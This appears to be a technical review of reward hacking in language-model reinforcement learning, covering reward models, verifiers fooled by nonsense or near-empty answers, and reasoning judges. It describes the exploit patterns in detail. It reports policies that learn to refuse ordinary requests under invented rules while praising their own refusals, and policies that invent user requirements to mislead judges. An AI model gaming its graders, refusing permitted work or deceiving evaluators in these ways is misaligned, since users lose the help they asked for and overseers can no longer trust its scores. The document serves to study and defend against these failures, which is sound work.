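The pointwise run is a clear case of exploitation. By step 60, the larger policy was writing responses at the 1,024-token limit. GPT-4 rated this policy as highly as the one trained with PrefBERT, but people rated it well below the untrained model. GPT-4 appears to favor longer responses, as the reward model does, which makes it a poor gold-standard judge here.

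BERTScore failed differently. During the larger policy's training, the reward rose by 0.25 and responses stayed short, but human ratings hardly changed and GPT-4's rating fell slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that BERTScore gave too weak a signal. The reference responses are another likely cause, because fine-tuning the smaller policy to imitate them gave a GPT-4 rating of 2.57, below the untrained model's 3.21. Rewarding closeness to the references could therefore make responses worse even if BERTScore measured closeness perfectly.

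The results by dataset support this explanation. On ELI5, where the references are informal Reddit answers, training the smaller policy on BERTScore lowered its rating from 3.61 to 2.34. On the other two datasets, the rating fell by only about 0.4. Training on PrefBERT with the same references did not cause this harm, probably because PrefBERT had been trained on quality ratings and could give a high score to a good answer that differed from the reference.

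The policy trained with PrefBERT has a reported average human rating of 3.36, which is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6), so at least one figure is wrong. Either way, its rating is the highest of the trained policies. The policy also used Markdown formatting in 81% of its responses, up from 29% before training. The raters often found formatted responses easier to read, but PrefBERT may also have rewarded formatting where it added nothing.

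This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. PrefBERT differs from the pointwise model in size, training data and access to a reference, and from BERTScore in training and how it compares the texts. GPT-4 and the human raters judged only the final policies, so the results can't show whether an embedding reward delays over-optimization.

### Preference embeddings

Preference embeddings don't need a reference answer. The general preference model (GPM), from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, encodes each response separately and learns vectors that predict people's choices. In two dimensions, if response i has the vector (aᵢ, bᵢ), the score for preferring i to j is

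s(i over j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

The probability of preferring response i is σ(s), where s is the score. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so their order can't bias the result. Comparing a response with itself gives a score of 0 and a probability of 50%, whereas cosine similarity would give 1.

If every response has the same second coordinate, say b = 1, the score becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Other vectors can represent cycles. For example, place three responses at equal angles around a circle:

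A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

s(A over B) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

s(B over C) = (−0.5)(−0.87) − (0.87)(−0.5) = 0.87

s(C over A) = (−0.5)(0) − (−0.87)(1) = 0.87

Since σ(0.87) ≈ 0.70, the model assigns a 70% probability to each of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of pointwise scores can represent this cycle. A policy trained on GPM's scores could still cycle through A, B and C indefinitely, as in the earlier example with win rates.

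For a group of eight responses, GPM needs eight encodings and then some arithmetic that takes little compute, whereas a pairwise cross-encoder has to run separately on every pair. The drawback is that GPM, like cosine similarity, never compares the words of two responses directly.

### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses GPM to try to stop a policy from exploiting a single aspect of quality. Its method, GPRL, gives each response a six-dimensional vector, which it treats as three separate planes. In each plane, it averages a response's scores against the rest of its group and normalizes the averages as GRPO would. It then adds the three results to get the response's advantage.

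Suppose one response has advantages of +1.5, −0.9 and −0.8 in the three planes, and another has −0.5, +0.4 and +0.3. The first totals −0.2 and the second +0.2, so training favors the more balanced response. Umer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a response's losses in the other planes outweigh its gain in one. The result follows from the addition. It doesn't show that real exploits have this pattern, since a confident falsehood might score well in all three planes.

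GPRL also monitors how much of the variation in scores comes from each plane. It measures drift as the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of training. If the shares begin equal and one plane's share grows to 60%, with the rest split evenly, drift is 0.15, and at 80% it is 0.46. When drift exceeds 0.2, a controller reduces the weight of the dominant plane, increases the weights of the others and strengthens the usual KL penalty on the policy.

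The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The pointwise model and GPM used the same preference data and underlying language model. SPPO and GPO both alternate between collecting a batch of responses and training on their scores. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses.

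| Training method | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Pointwise | 42.55% | 40.92% | 1,948 |
| SPPO | GPM | 39.45% | 41.64% | 2,385 |
| GPO | Pointwise | 40.37% | 38.56% | 1,969 |
| GPO | GPM | 38.98% | 41.54% | 3,249 |
| GRPO | Pointwise | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1,893 |
| GPRL | GPM | 56.51% | 48.33% | 1,600 |

The SPPO and GPO rows come closest to isolating the effect of the reward model. With both methods, switching to GPM made responses longer and lowered the length-controlled win rate, and the same happened with smaller reward models. GPM alone therefore didn't stop the policy from exploiting length, and may have made the problem worse.

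GPRL did much better and produced the shortest responses in the table. The number of planes mattered most. The length-controlled rate was 44.21% with one plane, 56.51% with three and 55.74% with six. A single plane can represent the cycle of A, B and C, so the ability to represent cycles probably explains little of the gain. Normalizing all three planes together instead of separately lowered the rate to 52.34% and increased the average length to 2,104.

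Longer runs show that several planes don't prevent a decline by themselves:

| Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.74% | 55.92% | 52.84% | 51.46% | 47.82% |
| On | 49.83% | 53.96% | 56.51% | 56.84% | 56.47% |

The controller seems to have stopped the decline, but its apparent effect at epoch 3 is puzzling. In the run without it, drift was only 0.11 at the end of that epoch, well below the 0.2 threshold at which the controller acts. Unless drift had briefly passed 0.2 earlier, the difference between the runs at that point may be due to chance. By epoch 5, drift without the controller had reached 0.27, which makes the later benefit more plausible. Umer and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between repeated runs.

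GPRL without its controller still scored 10.92 points higher than GRPO with the pointwise model at epoch 3, so the controller can't explain the whole advantage. Separate normalization might explain much of the rest, and it doesn't require preference embeddings. A developer could train three pointwise models on different aspects of quality, normalize their scores separately and add them. Umer and colleagues report no such run, so their results don't show whether preference embeddings work better than several ordinary scores.

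## Training with verifiers that check answers against a reference

When a math problem has a known answer, the reward only needs to depend on whether the policy's final answer matches it, which leaves much less room for a bias towards length or style. Programs usually check the match, but they reject some correct answers written in unfamiliar forms. Developers therefore also use language models as verifiers, which a policy can exploit.

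### Rules first, a model second

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on math answers from a strong reasoning model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 99% or higher. Recall, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, averaged 86% for a verifier that mostly matches strings and 92–93% for two that can parse mathematical notation. On general science questions, recall was 35–58%. In one case the rules rejected 45° because the reference was π/4, the same angle in radians.

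Recall also depends on how a developer sets up the rules. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an audit in which four common configurations accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

Huang and colleagues found that recall fell as the model writing the answers got stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems with more complicated answers. They propose a hybrid verifier in which rules check every answer first and a language model checks only those the rules reject. This keeps the rules' reliable acceptances and saves computation. But it offers little protection against exploitation, because a nonsense answer fails the rules and so always reaches the language model.

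### What happened in training

Huang and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR math problems. The runs differed in which model checked the answers that the rules rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training prompts as the gold judge, or "oracle". On ordinary answers, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

The verifier in one run was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specifically trained for verification. For another run, the researchers fine-tuned this model on about 20,000 of its own written judgments, using only those whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

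The more accurate verifier was worse for training. After about 450 steps, the reward it gave surged while the oracle's did not. Training then collapsed, and the oracle's reward dropped steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters.

When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second math dataset and on general science questions, the rewards diverged sooner, at about steps 400 and 200 respectively. The table also includes general-verifier, an openly available 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons before giving a verdict.

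| Model that checks the rules' rejections | Math score, DeepScaleR | Math score, Skywork-OR1 | Science score, WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Untrained reasoning model | 57.3 | – | – |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The math scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show the collapse. Even so, the fine-tuned verifier gave almost no improvement over rules alone on DeepScaleR and did worse on the other two collections. The policy did not exploit general-verifier on any of the three, so a verifier that reasons and has special training can go unexploited for a run of this length.

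Another run on DeepScaleR used xVerify-3B, one of a family of verifiers from *xVerify* (2025) that give a verdict without reasoning. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's at every reported checkpoint up to step 550. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers could partly cancel out in these averages, but a collapse like the one with the fine-tuned verifier would have produced a much larger gap. The policy's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose to 21.7, compared with 20.4 for the best checkpoint from the run that used the untrained reasoning model as verifier. The xVerify run continued for only about 100 steps past the point where the run with the fine-tuned verifier failed, and Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

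### How verifiers respond to nonsense

Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers directly for weaknesses by pairing 471 math problems with 13 kinds of answer that contained no solution, including stray punctuation, random characters, unsupported claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the verifier. The table's last column gives the average share of these answers that each verifier accepted. Recall again refers only to answers that the rules had rejected.

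| Verifier | Parameters | Reasons first | Trained to verify | Recall | Nonsense accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Yes | No | 0.54 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Yes | No | 0.49 | 12.3% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | 0.62 | 18.8% |
| general-verifier | 1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | 0.86 | 7.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.5 billion | No | Yes | 0.62 | 0.1% |
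| xVerify-3B | 3 billion | No | Yes | 0.78 | 0.4% |

Neither size nor accuracy explains why xVerify accepted the least nonsense. It is the smallest verifier in the table, and it had the same recall as the fine-tuned verifier that the policy exploited, with only slightly higher precision (0.79 against 0.73). Among the general-purpose models, larger ones usually accepted less nonsense, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 12.0%.

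Huang and colleagues call xVerify "discriminative" and the other verifiers "generative". These terms can be misleading, because xVerify is also a language model that writes its verdict as text. Its prompt restricts the output to one of two fixed labels. The comparison is therefore between verifiers that reason and verifiers that don't, and it doesn't test the linear head of a standard pointwise model.

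### Near-empty answers and larger judges

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar collapse with a much larger verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare its responses with reference answers. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and KL divergence from the starting policy surged despite a small KL penalty. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the policy's responses consisted of the same short phrase announcing that reasoning would follow, and the verifier accepted about 90% of all responses.

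Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty answers (punctuation or generic opening phrases) on five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 6.0%. GPT-4o was also the oracle in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so it may have overrated some policies there, although the prompts differed.

The result for Qwen2.5-72B looks hard to square with Huang and colleagues' test, in which the same model accepted only 1.2% of nonsense answers. Part of the explanation is probably the prompt. Huang and colleagues showed their untrained verifiers only the reference and the policy's answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt also included the question. When they removed it, acceptance fell sharply:

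| Verifier | Questions | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | GSM8K (school math) | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH (harder math) | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | NaturalReasoning (general) | 62.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NaturalReasoning | 15.2% | 2.3% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large model may solve the question itself and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of the policy's. That would explain why the 72-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one, and why removing the question helped the larger model so much. They noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally but did not test the explanation further. Removing the question is an easy precaution for math, but for many general questions the verifier needs to see the question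 to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

### Whether reasoning is the weak point

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's robustness. One is that xVerify gives its verdict immediately, so unlike a reasoning verifier, it writes no text beforehand that a nonsense answer could steer. The other is that learning to choose between two labels teaches a model to ignore features unrelated to correctness, while a model that learns to write whole judgments may pick up more accidental associations.

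Their examples give the first explanation some support. In one, the reference was 0.3 and the policy's answer was a single symbol. The fine-tuned verifier treated the symbol as notation for a set containing 0.3, then generated an argument that a set with one member equals that member. In another, it copied a string of random characters and labeled them equivalent to the reference without an argument.

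But verifiers can make these mistakes without reasoning. Several models failed badly with Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt, which called for only a "yes" or "no". The researchers also prompted four models to reason and took the majority of five verdicts from each. Average acceptance of near-empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, it fell from 85.6% to 42.5%. Reasoning can therefore make a verifier more or less robust, depending on the model and the questions.

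The second explanation fits another of their results. An existing verifier, which they call Multi-sub RM, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 160,000 labeled examples to answer only "yes" or "no". It accepted 1.1% of near-empty answers, compared with 12.6% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither model reasoned before answering, so the improvement came from training on verdicts, perhaps helped by a different prompt. The labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts most near-empty answers. Multi-sub RM did not pick up this weakness, probably because its training examples were mostly ordinary attempts at the questions.

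Training data could also explain much of the gap between xVerify and the verifier that failed. *xVerify* describes a dataset of long responses from reasoning models to difficult questions in many existing test sets, which GPT-4o and people labeled in several rounds. The failed verifier learned from only 1,000 math questions, with answers from one strong model that probably wrote little nonsense. The two verifiers also started from different models.

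The prompts also differed before and after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues included the question in the fine-tuned verifier's prompt but not in the original model's, which may account for some of the rise in accepted nonsense from 12.3% to 18.8%. The question can't account for everything, because xVerify also received it.

A better test would train two copies of the same model on the same labeled answers, with the same prompt, one to reason before its verdict and the other to give only the verdict. None of these papers reports such a test. Until someone runs it, xVerify's success is good evidence for using xVerify, but it is much weaker evidence against having a verifier reason before its verdict.

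### Adding near-empty answers to the training data

Zhao and colleagues repaired their verifier without changing its form. They took 20,000 questions from Multi-sub RM's training data, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. They labeled these sentences incorrect because a solution's first sentence usually restates the task without solving it. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these and the original 160,000 examples.

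The new verifier accepted near-empty answers 0.1% of the time on average. Its worst rate for any one answer on any set of questions was 2.9%, compared with 11.5% for Multi-sub RM. None of the test answers appeared in the added data, so the repair worked on at least some new wording and even on bare punctuation. The verifier lost little accuracy on ordinary answers. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM.

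As Gupta and Joshi point out, this was only an offline test, whereas a policy in training searches for whatever the repair missed. They also review *AdvJudge-Zero*, in which researchers repaired a judge in a similar way and then trained policies against it. The repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search still found short strings that the repaired judges accepted 9–31% of the time, so a longer run or a different policy might have exploited them.

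### Which weaknesses a policy finds

The untrained reasoning verifier accepted 12.3% of nonsense answers, yet the policy did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policies were too weak to find its flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more precise account. They multiply how often the policy writes a pattern by how often the verifier accepts it:

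exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted

Exposure is the number of rewarded exploits that the starting policy would produce in one training step. In one run, about 2.1% of responses contained an unsupported claim of authority, and the verifier accepted 61% of such claims. With 256 responses per step, the exposure was 256 × 0.021 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3. The verifier accepted a different empty claim more often, 90% of the time, but that claim appeared in only 0.6% of responses, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern, starting around step 60.

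Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against seven verifiers. The policy wrote nonsense on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three runs from an ordinary starting policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. For the other 33 runs, they first fine-tuned the policy to produce 14 kinds of nonsense at different rates. The policy exploited the verifier in 12 of those runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Exposure predicted later exploitation less well, because a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could overtake the first one.

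The experiment included both of Huang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning verifiers. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. The original is therefore not safe, and a policy doesn't have to be strong to exploit it. It only has to write nonsense that the verifier accepts, and do so often enough. The same policy never exploited xVerify-0.5B in six runs, although the policy had been fine-tuned to produce every pattern. This is stronger evidence of xVerify-0.5B's robustness than Huang and colleagues' single run, but only for these 14 patterns.

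All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy solved in one or two of eight attempts. GRPO helps explain this, because an exploit that earns the only reward in a group of eight gets the maximum advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.77 when it is one of five rewarded responses. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted exploit carried about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

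Blocking a known exploit may not help for long. When researchers used a rule to reject the pattern that the policy had exploited, the policy exploited another pattern instead, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later.

Lyu and colleagues also tested two models released in 2026, with the question left out of the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected almost every pattern but accepted one, a lone symbol, on 84.7% of problems. A verifier with a low average acceptance rate can therefore still have a single weakness large enough to ruin a training run. A developer should check the acceptance rate of each pattern and estimate how often the policy writes it.

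### Which errors do the most damage

Some verifier errors are fairly harmless. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, entirely at random. A correct answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so the policy still has a good reason to be correct. Gupta and Joshi summarize this with

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

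which is 0.7 here. Random errors shrink the difference in average reward by this factor, which mainly slows learning as long as J is positive. In one experiment that they review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a math benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30% reversed, so this tolerance isn't universal.

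Rules systematically reject correct answers written in particular forms, but a policy can't earn reward from a rejection. It may just learn to write answers in the form that the rules accept. These errors still slow learning and can lower the final score, as the 2.3-point gap between rules alone and the best hybrid on DeepScaleR suggests, but the harm is modest compared with that of a collapsed run.

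Wrong answers that a verifier accepts are dangerous when the policy can learn to produce them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier that accepted any response containing a certain word reduced a policy's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. The paper also shows that a verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can produce a worse policy. If the correct answer is 100, a verifier that accepts anything from 90 to 110 makes more errors than one that accepts only 100 to 110. But verifiers with a one-sided range, like the second, produced worse policies, probably because they pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

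Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward and correctness move in opposite directions. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the share of all responses that are correct is p(1 − q). Correctness then falls while reward rises whenever

p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p)

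For example, suppose the share of responses the verifier accepts (p) rises from 60% to 66%, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong (q) rises from 10% to 20%. The correct share of all responses then falls from 54% to 52.8%, because the loss from more frequent errors among accepted responses is larger than the gain from accepting more responses.

They also derive what makes q grow. Accepted errors contribute to the training update in proportion to their share, so common ones tend to become more common. The growth is faster if the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. If those changes instead favor correct responses over accepted errors, q can shrink even though the verifier rewards both equally.

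No one can detect this process from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove that a run in which every accepted response is correct can have the same prompts, responses, rewards and internal policy quantities as one in which some are wrong. People often recognize nonsense, but they do so using outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like, and plausible wrong answers are much harder to spot.

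Moya and colleagues therefore audit some or all of the accepted responses to check whether they are really correct. They subtract a correction from each update to make the audited errors less likely, after removing any part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. They tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

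The audits were unusually effective on this task because nearly all the errors came from one simple shortcut, which the policy had learned from examples before reinforcement learning began. Policies trained against a real verifier may find several unrelated exploits, and a small audit could miss the rarer ones. The guarantees also assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, but the rule-based verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected some correct answers.

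## Training with language-model judges on open-ended tasks

Most requests to a chat model have no reference answer, so a language-model judge has to assess responses without one. The evidence on whether the judge should reason first seems to conflict. In Huang and colleagues' tests of verifiers for math training, the ones that nonsense answers fooled least often gave their verdicts without reasoning first. On open-ended requests, policies trained against non-reasoning judges ended up with low scores from a stronger judge, while policies trained against some reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from it. But at least one of the policies trained against a reasoning judge had learned to mislead the stronger judge too.

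### Judges with and without reasoning

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the gold-judge design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored responses individually from 0 to 9, without a reference answer. They trained smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scores.

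Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first, so the same starting model could become either kind of judge. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score, a process called distillation. GRPO then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's:

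reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

If the gold score is 8, predicting 6 gets a reward of 0.95, predicting 0 gets 0.21, and an invalid score gets −1. This second stage mainly reduced badly formatted outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%, so the judges had already learned most of their skill by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps without a KL penalty. The reward was the judge's expected score. At regular intervals, the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. The prompts and optimizer settings were the same for every judge, but only the reasoning judges had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning.

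With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually reached the maximum training reward of 9, but all of them ended with low gold scores. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and declined later, as they did with larger reward models in the original gold-judge experiment.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too small to produce this result. Its policies' gold scores peaked and then fell, but they peaked higher and fell less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

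Accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, but of the two, only the reasoning judge produced policies with high gold scores.

### What the high gold scores rewarded

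Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added a favorable evaluation of its own refusal. In one example, the policy declined a user's request for a short essay on personal habits. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real in its reasoning and gave the refusal the maximum score.

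Refusing to write a harmless essay is worse than writing a mediocre one, so the policy had exploited the reasoning judge. The exploit also worked on the gold judge, so the gold score did not reveal it. The capture index would not reveal it either, since it is close to 0 whenever measured and gold reward rise together.

The exploit worked even though the judges' prompt already included an instruction to give very low marks to responses crafted to win high ones. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

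The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include coding and math. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the different starting models.

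An exploit learned against a reasoning judge can transfer to the gold judge, whereas exploits learned against the non-reasoning judges mostly did not. These results therefore don't show that reasoning judges resist exploitation. Some of the slow gain before step 700 may have been real improvement, but Liu and colleagues report no human ratings that could confirm it.

An exploit that transfers to other judges is more dangerous for a developer. The developer can use a stronger judge to detect that a policy has exploited a non-reasoning judge, but the Llama policy would have passed that check and appeared successful on a public benchmark.

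### Why the exploit transferred

Distillation may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Alternatively, reasoning may have blocked the easier exploits, leaving only those that also work on strong judges. Further experiments by Liu and colleagues help distinguish these explanations. In the table, "copied" means the judge learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
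|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, copied reasoning, 43 tokens on average | 79.9 | Low |
| 8B, copied reasoning, 200 tokens | 86.0 | Intermediate |
| 8B, copied reasoning, 982 tokens | 89.3 | High |

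The most informative comparison is between the two 4-billion-parameter judges. Both reason, and their agreement with the gold judge differs by less than one point. Of the two, only the judge distilled from the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with high gold scores. Reasoning alone was therefore not enough, which favors the explanation that distillation passed on the gold judge's weaknesses.

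GPT-4.1's verdicts complicate this explanation, because a weakness peculiar to gpt-oss-120b would not have affected GPT-4.1. Perhaps many language models tend to accept an invented rule, and distillation strengthened that tendency in the Qwen judges. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs supervision of its reasoning to be effective. That is true if the aim is a high gold score, but the supervision may also have taught the judge to make the gold judge's mistakes.

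For the run with rubrics, the gold judge wrote grading criteria for each prompt, and the non-reasoning judge used them both in its own training and when scoring the policy. With rubrics, the non-reasoning judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still exploited it. Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties of four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the Llama policy and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and the policy exploited the judge in every run.

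The researchers varied the length of the judges' reasoning by setting the gold judge to low, medium or high effort and training an 8-billion-parameter judge on each set of outputs. Policies trained against the judge with the shortest reasoning earned high training rewards sooner and had the lowest gold scores. But the gold judge evaluated the policies at high effort, so the judge with the longest reasoning was also most like the evaluator. Policies trained against it may have scored well because it was harder to exploit or because it shared more of the gold judge's weaknesses.

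### When the judge compares two responses

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8-billion-parameter judges that read two responses and choose the better one. The reward for each of the Llama policy's responses was that response's win rate within its group. Judges with reasoning agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of test pairs, and judges without reasoning agreed on 90.0%.

The pattern was the same with pairwise judges. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge severely exploited it, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge improved its gold score. This is evidence against treating pairwise comparison as a safeguard, because the exploitation occurred even though the non-reasoning judge read both responses and the reward was a capped win rate. Liu and colleagues measured policies trained with pairwise and pointwise judges on different scales, so the results don't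 establish which kind of judge is more robust. Training took about six times as long with pairwise judges, so they did not run larger experiments.

The policy trained against the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, compared with 39.1% on the hard prompts for the policy trained against the pointwise judge. The pairwise judge's policy had also learned to mislead the judge. One of its methods was to add requirements that the user had never set and that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark down the other response for missing them.

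### Access to a correct answer

A comparison from ByteDance suggests that access to a correct answer matters more than the judge's architecture. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained policies with PPO and tracked test scores on tasks with different rewards.

One reward came from a pointwise Bradley–Terry model. Another came from a generative model that compared the policy's response with a second text and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks such as math, the second text was a known correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, it was the response that the Bradley–Terry model ranked highest among several from the starting policy. The remaining tasks used specialized verifiers, such as a program that runs the policy's code.

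| Reward | Access to a correct answer or test | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Task verifiers | Yes | Rose throughout training |
| Generative model with a correct answer | Yes | Rose until about step 2,800 |
| Bradley–Terry model, or generative model without a correct answer | No | Rose until about step 2,100, then fell |

Shen and colleagues report the same peak and decline for the two quite different architectures in the last row. But the policy improved for about 700 more steps when the generative model had a correct answer.

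However, each reward was used on different tasks, and creative writing might be easier to exploit than math under any reward. The generative model that judged without a correct answer could also be affected by errors from the Bradley–Terry model that chose its comparison text. A cleaner test would run the same generative model twice on the same math problems, with the correct answer withheld in one run.

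Having the correct answer may help a judge tell similar responses apart. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by how much the wording of the policy's responses varied. When the responses were nearly identical, the generative model given the correct answer still gave them clearly different scores, while the version without it barely distinguished them. In math, changing one digit can make an answer wrong. A judge that can't tell whether the digit is right may respond mainly to larger differences in wording and style, which the policy can change without improving its answers. This analysis also compares different tasks, so the difference may not come entirely from the correct answer.

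A policy can exploit a reward model even when its responses are compared with a good answer. On newly collected prompts, about 90% of the policy's responses scored above 0.5, which was meant to indicate that they were better than the comparison text. Shen and colleagues read the high-scoring responses and found many that exploited the reward model and were worse than the comparison text. Higher scores were associated with more frequent and more severe exploitation.

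The choice of prompts also affected how long training kept improving test scores. Shen and colleagues took the 10% of new prompts on which the policy's responses had scored lowest and added them to the original prompts. Test scores then kept rising between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while a run with the same reward models on only the original prompts levelled off.

### Reconciling the results on reasoning

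The experiments differ in their tasks, in how the reasoning judges learned, and in how the researchers measured success:

| Experiment | Task | What the reasoning judge learned from | Gold standard | Better result with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Math with reference answers | Its own judgments that matched GPT-4o's verdicts | GPT-4o | Non-reasoning verifier |
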